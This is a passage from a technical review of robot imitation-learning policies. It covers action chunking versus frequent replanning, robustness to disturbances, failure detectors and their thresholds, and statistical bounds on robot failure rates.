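With eight frames of memory, policies that looked every two actions succeeded in 35 of 40 trials across both tasks, compared with 23 of 40 for those that looked every eight, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their advantage over the best short-memory policies, which succeeded in 31 of 40, is within the margin of error. On the simulated table-leg task, with 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the gain was also small, from 90.6% to 93.2%. The evidence is stronger that frequent looking stops being harmful once the policy has enough memory. The last row suggests that too much memory can also hurt, because the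 policy needs more data to learn which parts of a longer history matter.

The two explanations are compatible, and neither group disputes that both mechanisms exist. Zhang and colleagues found that longer chunks helped on a tool-hanging task even when the expert needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the small training set, or the expert's success rate of about 70%, explains that result. How much each mechanism matters probably depends on how much data the developers have.

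### Following a single error

Both groups judged chunks mainly by how well the whole policy performed. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, instead followed individual errors through twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of many moments, Goyal added a small error to one action, about as large as the policy's usual prediction error, and compared the run that followed with an undisturbed one. In one version, the robot carried out the rest of its actions without looking. In the other, the policy replanned at every step. Goyal then fitted the gap between the two runs with

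log(gap after j steps) ≈ α + λj

where a positive λ means that the error grows and a negative one that it shrinks. A state counted as stable if the fitted gap at least halved over the window, and as unstable if it at least doubled, provided that the repeated runs agreed well enough. Everything else was unresolved. The table gives shares of states from the demonstrations, with no replanning.

| Task | Stable, over 24 steps | Unresolved, over 24 steps | Unstable, over 24 steps | Unstable, over 8 steps |
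|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Hanging a tool | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Making coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| Turning on a tap | 1.0% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 84.5% |

Clearly stable states were rare in all twelve tasks. The share of unstable states depended mostly on the window, because the gap usually opened in the first few steps and then levelled off. Some of that early growth may be the arm taking a few steps to respond to the altered command. The levelling off is more informative, because damping at a fixed rate would eventually close the gap, and in most cases it stayed open.

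These figures don't rule out weak damping. If the system removed 2% of an error at each step, 62% would remain after 24 steps, and Goyal would label the state unresolved. But damping that weak would have little practical use. In the example of a policy that can make errors four times larger, the chunk would have to be 69 actions long. Goyal also found that the rate varied widely between states of the same task, so no single value of ρ describes any of these tasks well.

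Replanning didn't do much better. It often stopped an error from growing but hardly ever made a growing error clearly shrink. Goyal attributes this to the training data, which contained expert demonstrations but no deliberate disturbances or recoveries, and recommends adding them.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that policies do best when they take a new observation after every action or two, because the two studies measured different things. A robot that has drifted 1 cm to the left can pick up the cup from there without returning to its original path, and Goyal's measure would show no correction. Goyal didn't test whether replanning made the tasks succeed more often. The policies also differed, and Zeng and colleagues found the advantage only with memoryless experts or a long enough memory.

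### Disturbances and moving targets

Feedback should matter most when something pushes the robot or the target moves. Vaaler, Job and colleagues (2026) compared chunks of eight actions with single steps, using the same network and training method, in *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control*. They also tested their own method, which replans at every step but starts from its previous plan. It adds a little noise to the next few actions in that plan and more to the later ones, and a network turns the result into a new plan. The robot therefore tends to continue what it is doing but can still change its later actions. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure either the success rate or how well the object covered its goal.

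| Simulated test | Chunks of eight | Single steps | Adaptive Mean Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks into drifting goal zones | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Stacking one block | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Stacking two blocks | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Executing one action at a time worked better than executing chunks of actions when the goal drifted, but much worse at stacking, where people had demonstrated several strategies. A policy that replans from scratch can switch between strategies halfway through. When Vaaler and colleagues added random pushes to the robot's movements in two other tasks, the policy that used chunks was the least robust on average and Adaptive Mean Flow was the most.

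The method also plans quickly, taking 14 milliseconds on a single graphics card, compared with 54 for the ordinary chunk policy. Speed can't explain the simulated results, because the simulator waits for the policy. A slower version that also reused its previous plan averaged 0.76, so much of the gain over single steps came from keeping to a plan.

The evidence from real robots is more limited. When the arm had to pick up a block from a conveyor belt moving at 11.5 to 15.3 cm/s, Adaptive Mean Flow succeeded in 22 of 40 trials and the chunk policy in 19, a difference too small to show which is better. All the methods did better at the highest speed than at the second highest. Vaaler and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few examples of some speeds, and that this mattered as much as the speed itself. Keeping to the previous plan also caused failures. When placing a lid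 on a box, Adaptive Mean Flow usually failed because it lined up the lid correctly but never let go.

### Changing the scene halfway through

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, tested larger disturbances on fourteen policies, including VLAs and WAMs. Their benchmark has 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair are identical until the robot's hand nears its target. One run then continues as before, while the other is changed. For example, the target or its destination moves, the camera shifts, or an obstacle appears. None of the eight kinds of change alters mass or friction.

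Every policy's success rate fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Between 21% and 56% of the runs that would have succeeded now failed. Moving the target was the most harmful change for eleven of the fourteen policies. Neither VLAs nor WAMs were consistently more robust, so training a policy to predict video did not reliably improve its ability to react.

A lack of new observations explains little of this. In at least 87.7% of runs, the policy received a new picture after the change. Some policies first carried out actions left over from the old plan, typically two for π0.5 and seven for Cosmos-Policy. To test the effect of this delay, the researchers varied how often four policies received a new picture, on 800 of the pairs. At all 18 settings, success was still 11 to 23 points lower with a change than without. X-VLA's success after a change even rose from 10.8% with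 a new picture every two actions to 39.2% with one every 16, although it also planned longer chunks at the longer intervals.

Another test separated the difficulty of a new camera position from that of switching to it halfway. The table gives each policy's success rates over 1,000 cases.

| Policy | Original camera position | New position from the start | New position halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
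| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA can hardly do the tasks from the new camera position, so new pictures from there are of little use to it. HiMem-WAM handles the new view whenever it appears. But in 84 cases across the three policies, the policy succeeded from either camera position and failed only when the camera moved halfway through the task. In 13 of these, the policy had no actions left over from before the move. It had a new picture from a position it could work from, but still didn't recover from the state it was in.

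### The correction has to be right

The box formula gives a way to combine these results. In

e(n+1) = (1 − gk) e(n)

let g now stand for how strongly the policy has learned to correct a deviation. An engineer can set g for a box. A policy that learns by imitation acquires it from data, and it can have a different value in every state. If the demonstrations never showed a recovery from some state, g there may be close to 0, and the error stays as it is however often the robot looks. If g is negative, or so large that gk exceeds 2, looking more often makes the error grow faster. This is a simplification, since real errors have many dimensions, but it accounts for most of what the experiments found.

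Executing actions in chunks helps a policy with a bad g because the policy applies g less often, and it works best if the system damps errors while each chunk runs. DAgger and added noise improve g by supplying examples of recovery. A longer memory helps when the right correction depends on earlier events, which is why memory helped Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing arm cope with friction it couldn't measure. The conveyor belt and shifted-camera results are also consistent with this explanation, because fresh observations helped less in conditions the policy had not learned to handle.

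Model predictive control doesn't copy a demonstrator, so hidden pauses and missing recoveries don't affect it. Zeng and colleagues note that such planners generally do best when they replan as fast as possible. But a planner computes its correction from a forward model, and if that model underestimates the box's sliding distance by a factor of two or more, replanning won't bring the box to rest at the mark.

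### Slow models and fast events

Even a policy that has learned the right correction has to produce it in time. By the end of a chunk, the robot is acting on a picture whose age is

planning time + (actions in the chunk × time per action)

For the chunk policy on the conveyor belt, that is 0.054 + 8 × 0.1 seconds, or about 0.85 seconds, during which the fastest belt moves 13 cm. For Adaptive Mean Flow, it is 0.11 seconds, during which the same belt moves less than 2 cm. A good policy can anticipate the belt's steady motion, but not a person knocking the block sideways.

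These were small networks, whereas Cosmos-Policy needs 390 milliseconds for each prediction. In that time, the belt moves 6 cm and the box on the slippery table completes its slide. Planning time also sets a minimum for the execution horizon. A robot that carries out 25 actions a second needs at least ten actions ready to keep moving while it plans. Such a model therefore can't use the horizons of one or two actions that worked best for Zeng and colleagues unless the robot moves more slowly or stops to plan.

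Some developers combine a slow model with a fast one. In *Closed-Loop Action Chunks with Dynamic Corrections for Training-Free Diffusion Policy*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an existing policy to plan whole chunks of actions and train a small network to adjust each action just before the robot carries it out. The small network compares recent camera frames to detect what has moved. In a simulated pushing task with changing conditions, this raised success by 19% with 5% more computation.

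Zeng and colleagues object that fast networks of this type can usually only refine the slow model's plan. Refinement may be enough if the target moves by a centimetre. If it moves to the other side of the table, the robot needs a new plan from the slow model. Until that arrives, the robot has to stop or continue with the outdated plan.

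## Whether a robot can tell that it has left its training conditions

Before a robot can abandon an outdated plan, it needs some sign that the plan has gone wrong. Engineers can add a detector, a program that runs alongside the policy, scores each new observation or action chunk, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure how unusual the input is, how uncertain the model's output is, or how likely the task is to fail, and one of these is often high when another is low.

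### Unusual, unsure or failing

A robot may succeed even in a scene unlike those in its training data. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues trained two policies to wipe up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave the robot a green one. The policies still succeeded in 52% and 76% of 50 attempts.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors can raise false alarms when they treat every unusual scene as a failure. In one of its simulated tests, two robots had to close boxes whose sizes lay outside the training range, and the policy succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how far the scene was from familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run.

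A policy's uncertainty can also be high when nothing is wrong. If some demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and others steered right, a good policy's possible actions will vary widely, even though either route would work.

On the other hand, an image can look familiar even though an object's weight has changed, as with the box in Suliga and colleagues' experiment. Sometimes the policy continues even when the failure is visible. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that misses a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

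### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same job. PETS, a planning method from 2018, used an ensemble of forward models, each trained on a different random sample of the same recordings. Where there are plenty of recordings, the models make similar predictions because they have all been fitted to similar data. Their predictions differ more where recordings are scarce, so the spread indicates how little the data cover a given case.

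Suppose two models of the sliding box are trained on the first table, and one learns the straight line while the other learns the correct curve. At 1.5 m/s their predictions differ by 14 cm, which is a clear warning that the training data don't cover such a hard shove. For a shove at 0.5 m/s on the slippery table, they predict 3.4 and 3.2 cm. These predictions nearly agree, but the box slides 6.4 cm. Because both models learned from the same table, their disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar action but not a hidden change in friction.

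Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to train and run a model. Xu and colleagues left them out of their tests for this reason, and because a method that needs less computation had done better in earlier work. That method, random network distillation, uses a network with fixed random weights. Developers train a second network to copy the first network's outputs on familiar data. The second network usually copies them poorly on unfamiliar data, so its error can serve as the score.

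### Distance from the training data

Other detectors measure directly how far an observation is from the training data. The distance between raw pixels would mean little, so they use features from inside a network. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take the features just before a VLA's final layer and compute

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f holds the current features, μ their averages over the training data, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, squares the result and adds everything up. A deviation of 5 therefore adds 25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10.

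The VLAs in these tests generate actions from random noise, and changing the noise would change the features. Seligmann and colleagues therefore use the same noise sample every time they measure the distance. They also compute a separate distance for each action in the chunk and keep the largest.

Xu and colleagues instead train a network to turn familiar observations into bell-curve noise. If O is an observation and u(O) is the network's estimate of the direction from O to the noise, the score is

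‖O + u(O)‖²

The network maps a familiar observation to a typical distance from the centre of the bell curve and tends to map an unfamiliar one farther out. It trains only on successful demonstrations, so it doesn't need examples of failures, which are slow to collect and come in many forms. However, its score measures how unusual the scene is rather than whether the task is failing.

### Predictions that don't come true

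A WAM that generates video has already predicted what the scene should look like after each action, so a detector can compare that prediction with the camera image. A simple difference between the two is a crude score. Maes and colleagues found that prediction error barely separated successful plans from failed ones. One possible reason, given in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), is that measuring the distance to one predicted outcome may penalise valid alternatives. For example, a gripper that approaches a cup from the other side doesn't match the prediction but may still pick up the cup.

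Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, train a network to tell harmful mismatches between predicted and real images from harmless ones. Its inputs are both images, the actions in between and the time since the prediction. They train it first on simulated runs in which they disturbed the robot's commands and could label exactly when the robot went off course, then on ordinary runs labelled only as successes or failures.

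With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on LIBERO, the trained network detected 33 of 34 failed runs (97.1%). A simple distance between image features detected 25 (73.5%), and a comparison of pixels detected 23 (67.6%). The test was small, and these counts include alarms that came too late to help.

All these comparisons can be made only after the robot has acted. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also estimates the risk beforehand. One network learns from successful and failed runs to give the current image a risk score. A second network takes the first network's features and the proposed action chunk, and predicts what the features will be after the robot carries out the chunk. The same scoring rule turns the predicted features into a future risk score, and the detector raises an alarm if either score is too high.

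To check whether the forecast depended on the actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. The forecast's balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, so random guessing scores 50%.

### Plans that keep changing

If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes the first eight before predicting again, its new prediction covers the same time steps as the eight unused actions. A detector can compare the two predictions for those steps. Large differences mean that the planned actions keep changing.

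Agia and colleagues compare whole sets of possible chunks rather than single ones, because one chunk may go left around an obstacle and the next right purely by chance. Their method, STAC, adds up the differences over the run. Seligmann and colleagues use only the one chunk that the policy produces anyway. They divide the difference by the speed of the hand, since a disagreement of 1 cm matters more in a slow, precise movement, and then smooth the result:

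new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest difference

If the score starts at zero, one sudden change of plan with a difference of 1 raises it by only 0.1. If the same difference recurs in every chunk, the score passes 0.5 after seven chunks. The smoothing thus lets the robot change its plan once without an alarm, but it also delays the alarm when the plan keeps changing.

In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, this score worked well when the robot made jerky movements, while the distance from training data was better at catching a robot that kept repeating a failed attempt. Their detector raises an alarm if either score is too high. It can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

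For failures like these, Agia and colleagues combined STAC with a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and judges whether the robot is making progress. They call the combination Sentinel. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a steady, consistent way, STAC alone detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%. The video was essential, because GPT-4o reported a failure in every successful run of the box-closing test when it was given only a single image.

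### Classifiers trained on failures

If developers have recordings of failures, they can train a classifier to recognise them. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on a VLA's internal features from successful and failed runs of many tasks, because failures on different tasks can produce similar features. On one benchmark, a failing policy often made unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view, and its features then fell in the same region whatever the task. A small network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these values up during the run. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

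A classifier trained this way could learn to detect long runs rather than failures. In LIBERO, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so run length alone would separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this problem by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them. The difference in length may also inflate the 97.1% figure for the WAM detector, because Qin and colleagues score each run by its highest value, and a longer run has more chances to reach a high one.

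### Setting the threshold

A score is of little use without a threshold above which it counts as too high. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past runs, with an error rate that is guaranteed as long as new runs resemble the old ones.

An engineer might record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the threshold is the score at position

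(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.05) = 95

counting from the smallest. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

That 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have recorded. For any particular set, the true rate usually lies between about 2% and 10%. The method needs at least 19 runs to guarantee that average. Agia and colleagues had ten calibration runs for Sentinel's real-robot test. With ten runs, even a threshold set at the highest score only limits false alarms to an average of one run in 11, or about 9%.

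The calculation uses no failed runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the detector can miss. A detector that scored runs at random would satisfy the guarantee and miss about 95% of failures.

Combining detectors raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and either one can stop the robot, false alarms can stop up to 10% of the runs that would have succeeded. An engineer who wants 5% overall can set each detector to 2.5%, but both will then miss more failures.

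A single threshold can also be too crude, because scores often rise at particular stages of a task, such as a grasp. Xu and colleagues let it vary with time:

threshold(t) = m(t) + h × w(t)

Here m(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and w(t) reflects how much those scores normally vary. They compute both from some of the calibration runs and use the rest to choose h by the same ranking method as before. This time-varying threshold suits tasks with regular timing. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold because some of their tasks, such as one with a drawer, varied greatly in length.

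### How many failures the detectors catch

Sentinel detected all ten failures on a real robot pushing a chair and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Its average detection time was 9.6 seconds. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as about 70%.

Xu and colleagues ran a larger comparison of detectors trained without examples of failure. With the best detector chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A detector would score 76% if, for example, it caught 57% of failures and gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs. Their own noise-based score was the most consistent, and it usually raised an alarm before a successful run would have finished. It took about 0.04 seconds per step in simulation, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, which sampled 256 action chunks each time.

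ReAP is one of the strongest recent detectors, and Liu and colleagues tested it on VLAs and a WAM. This table shows separate rates calculated from the combined scores they report. The last column gives the average time of the first alarm as a share of the whole run, counting only the failures that ReAP detected.

| Policy | Failures detected | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (a VLA), LIBERO | 81% | 27% | 17% |
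| π0 (a VLA), LIBERO | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| π0.5 (a VLA), RoboTwin | 86% | 29% | 19% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 66% | 11% | 39% |

These rates are averages over five threshold settings, with intended false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%. The average setting is 15% for each of ReAP's two risk scores, so a combined rate near 30% is about the maximum for these settings. FIPER, an older detector that combines measures of unusual observations and uncertain actions, caught 69% of OpenVLA's failures with 7% false alarms, but its average alarm came 73% of the way through the run. Which detector is better depends on how disruptive a false alarm is and how soon the robot has to react.

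On three real tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. ReAP adds about 14 milliseconds to each policy decision.

Long tasks are harder because a small slip may matter only much later. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the features predicted by an action-conditioned world model into a network that retains information from the whole run so far. On household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps, its balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. These figures use the best threshold for each method, so a robot in use would probably do somewhat worse.

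A detector that works for one policy may also be poor for another. Seligmann and colleagues compared six detectors on LIBERO-Plus, using a measure of how well each finds failures without false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Of the six, STAC scored highest on the policy X-VLA, at 1.00, and lowest on π0.5, at 0.45. Their own combined detector scored 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.72 on π0.5. How often each policy fails affects this measure, but that wouldn't explain why STAC ranked first on one policy and last on the other.

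### New tasks and hidden changes

Robots are supposed to learn new tasks, so a failure detector that works only on the tasks it was trained on would be of limited use. *SAFE* therefore tests its detector on tasks left out of training. It measures the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one; guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the average for one version of the detector fell only from 81% on familiar tasks to 78% on new ones.

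On a real arm with 13 tasks, the same version fell from 87% to 64%. The real tasks were more varied, and the features of successful and failed runs no longer formed visibly separate groups. The internal signs of failure that looked general in simulation may therefore have been specific to the few ways those policies failed.

The researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks, and on three of the five benchmarks the new tasks also produced more false alarms than the limit allowed. The guarantee applies only if the new runs resemble the calibration runs, so this result doesn't contradict the theory.

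Most of the changes in these detector tests are visible, such as a different object size, a moved camera or a new towel colour. The tests therefore give little direct evidence about whether the detectors notice hidden changes in weight or friction, but each detector's design suggests what it could detect. A detector that scores single images can't react to a change that no single image shows. ReAP's forecast has the same limit because it starts from the current image and the proposed actions.

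A detector that compares predicted with observed motion can pick up a hidden change once the robot has moved something. For instance, Kumar and colleagues' walking robot detected the oil under its feet only after its feet had begun to slip.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A correct alarm helps only if enough time remains to act on it. Suppose the robot shoves the box at 0.5 m/s on the slippery table, with the edge 5 cm away. A camera takes a picture every 0.04 seconds, and the detector raises an alarm when the box is more than 1 cm from its predicted position. After 0.08 seconds the difference is 0.6 cm. After 0.12 seconds it is 1.4 cm, and the alarm sounds. By then the box has slid 4.6 cm, and it goes over the edge less than 0.02 seconds later, too soon for any arm to catch it.

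Slower failures leave more time for detection. Agia and colleagues use STAC to detect erratic movements, which can do damage quickly, and the vision-language model to detect when a robot is making no progress. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a question about a video, which is acceptable when a robot is stuck but too slow when it is about to hit something.

Some alarms seem to come before the failure. *SAFE* used videos of failed runs to mark when a person would have stepped in. For one policy in simulation, the detector flagged 40% of the failures right after the first time step. Nothing could have gone wrong by then, so the detector must have picked up signs that this policy often fails at that task or from that starting position. Such an alarm is still useful because a robot that hasn't started can easily decline the task. However, a detector that raises many alarms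 is also more likely to raise early ones. ReAP's two earliest average alarm times in the table come with its two highest false-alarm rates.

### Stopping, retreating, replanning or asking for help

Most of these studies measure only how well a detector raises the alarm, and there is much less evidence about what the robot should do next. Liu and colleagues, for instance, let the robot carry on after an alarm so that they could compare detectors on identical runs.

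Stopping is the simplest response, and it works when the scene stays stable while the robot is still. An arm holding a cup can freeze, but an arm that freezes with a jug tilted will keep pouring. Retreating returns the arm to a familiar position but doesn't undo changes to the scene, such as a box that has slid away or water that has spilled. Both responses also leave the task unfinished.

The robot could finish the task by replanning, but the new plan comes from the same policy, now in a situation its demonstrations may not cover. Qin and colleagues tested replanning with a WAM that failed in 86 of 4,000 LIBERO runs. When an alarm made the WAM replan with its original instruction, the total number of successful runs rose by three. Replanning did not improve results on LIBERO-Plus.

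Their own method uses the predicted image as a target. A vision-language model compares the image with the current scene and writes a short instruction, such as to pick up the bottle that should already be in the gripper. The WAM tended to ignore instructions, so the researchers amplified their effect on the video it generates:

v = v(none) + γ × [v(instruction) − v(none)]

Here v is the direction in which the WAM changes the noisy video at each step, computed both with and without the instruction. At γ = 1, the ordinary setting, the WAM predicted nearly the same future as before. At γ = 5, it predicted that the arm would pick up the cup, as instructed.

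With this method, ten more LIBERO runs succeeded, which removes about one failure in nine. On LIBERO-Plus, success rose only from 72.60% to 72.98%, or about six more successes in 1,698 runs. The detector caught 33 of 34 failures but led to very few rescues, so recovering from a failure was evidently harder for this WAM than detecting one.

A person can often handle situations that the policy can't, but people are slow and their attention is limited. If a robot makes 200 attempts a day, 196 of which would succeed, a detector that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successes produces about three real alarms and ten false ones a day. As the policy improves, a larger share of the alarms are false, and the person is more likely to stop taking them seriously. Asking for help also works only if the robot can wait safely for an answer.

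### When the detector fails too

A detector is usually also a learned model, often trained on the same recordings as the policy, so it may fail under the shift it is meant to detect.

In tests on a real robot, Xu and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds in familiar conditions, then crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold or changed the colour of the cleaning towel. Some detectors flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. In simulation, the same approach still worked when the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm partway through a run. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the altered scene helped on the real robot, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a changed scene.

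Xu and colleagues point out that many of the successful runs in altered scenes were slow or jerky, so an alarm was perhaps appropriate for some of them. It is also easy to notice when a detector raises too many alarms. If the intended false-alarm rate is 5%, three or more alarms in ten successful runs would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so an engineer would soon suspect that the threshold was wrong.

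The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended mainly on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the images. A detector like that could miss a change that a person would see at once.

Checks that don't depend on the policy's training data offer some protection. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* notes that dedicated checks may be enough for simple sensor faults, such as a frozen camera. A force sensor in the wrist could show that a carton is heavier than expected as soon as the robot starts to lift it, whatever the carton looks like. But an engineer has to think of each check in advance, and someone has to let the robot fail in a new kitchen to measure how many failures the detectors still miss there.

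## Whether the chance and extent of failure can be bounded

The most direct way to estimate how often a robot fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose a robot pushes its box to the mark 50 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5.8%. One failure in the 50 trials would raise that limit to 9.1%.

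A robot that makes 200 attempts a day could pass this test and still fail nearly 12 times a day. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that pace, 2,995 trials would take about 120 hours, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the policy. Most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). Even 20 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 14%.

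The limit also holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled. Suppose one kitchen in ten has a slippery table on which the robot always fails, and that it never fails in the others. If the engineers run all 50 trials in one randomly chosen kitchen, there is a 90% chance that they will see no failures and calculate a limit of 5.8%, although the true failure rate across kitchens is 10%. If they instead run one trial in each of 50 randomly chosen kitchens, there is a 99.5% chance that they will see at least one failure.

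### From the model's error to the robot's performance

If a forward model is nearly right, a policy should do nearly as well on the real robot as it does in the model. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, bounds the difference between the two. Suppose the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The total, called the policy's value, is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

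Let ε measure the model's error. To compute it, take the difference between the model's probability and the true probability for every possible next state, and add up the differences. If ε is no larger than this in any state and the rewards are known, the policy's value in the model and its value in reality differ by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With ε = 0.01, the model puts only half a percent of the probability in the wrong place at each step, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it shouldn't be. The formula still allows a gap of 49.5 out of a possible 100. A policy worth 90 in the model might be worth about 40 on the robot, so the bound is almost useless.

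Part of the trouble is the formula itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the model misplace another half percent at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much probability the model and reality still share, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. The largest possible gap is then

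1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

or 33.1 in the same example. No formula that uses only ε and γ can do better, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this gap. In essence, the model predicts that the robot will earn full reward forever, while the real robot has a 0.5% chance at each step of getting into a state where it never earns anything again. Within 100 steps, the chance that this has happened is 39%. If the robot also uses the model to choose its policy, it can lose up to twice the gap compared with the best possible policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train the simulator, rather than from better analysis of the gap.

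It is also hard to determine ε, because the lemma only applies if the value holds in every state, including those nobody has recorded. And ε depends on how much the predicted and actual outcomes overlap, regardless of how far apart they are. If a model predicts with certainty that the box stops at 3.2 cm, but it always stops at 3.3 cm, ε takes its largest value, 2, just as it would if the box always fell off the table.

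A second version of the lemma in the survey uses the average error on recorded data, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows how quickly such a term can grow. If two policies choose differently with a probability of at most δ in any state, the chance that their runs have diverged by step t can be as high as tδ. With δ = 0.01, the recorded runs may be no guide after 100 steps. The paper concludes that the bound doesn't apply to actions that never appear in the validation data, and a planner searching for the best predicted result can easily choose such actions.

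### Guarantees from a sample of environments

Engineers can avoid having to analyze model error separately by testing the robot and its software as a single unit in many environments. Simply counting failures requires environments that the developers didn't use for training. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) derives a guarantee from the training environments themselves, even though the policy was fitted to them.

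Their method trains a probability distribution P over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. The developers must fix a starting distribution P₀ before they see any of the environments. If the N training environments are independent samples from the same source as the robot's future ones, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

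KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. Memorising the training environments would usually require moving the distribution a long way, and the larger KL would weaken the guarantee.

With 1,000 environments, KL = 5 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the added term is √(13.75/2000), or about 8.3 percentage points. A policy that fails in 5% of its training environments therefore has a true failure rate of at most 13.3%, with 99% confidence. The added term would be 25 points with 100 environments and 2.7 points with 10,000.

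Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that drives at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders and steers using a depth sensor. Training set the weight of each of 50 simple steering rules. The guarantees in the table come from a slightly tighter version of the formula and hold with 99% confidence. The actual rates are estimates from 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Actual collision rate |
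|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These limits are useful, but they apply to a very simple policy. For a neural network that grasps objects, the guaranteed success rate was only 70.6% after training on 2,000 objects. With 1,000 environments, a KL divergence of about 2,000 makes the added term 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A VLA with billions of weights would probably have a far larger KL divergence than that unless its developers trained only a small part of it.

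The team also tried the method on a small drone. Based on simulated flights in 1,000 environments, the method guaranteed a success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. That result is consistent with the guarantee, but also with a failure rate as high as 28%. The guarantee covers simulated flights and extends to hardware only if the real drone behaves like the simulated one.

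### How a shift weakens a guarantee

Every statistical guarantee of this type assumes that the robot's future conditions come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If they don't, the failure rate can rise by at most the total variation distance d between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and failure is one such event. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves the general rule that the average of any bounded quantity changes by at most d times its range.

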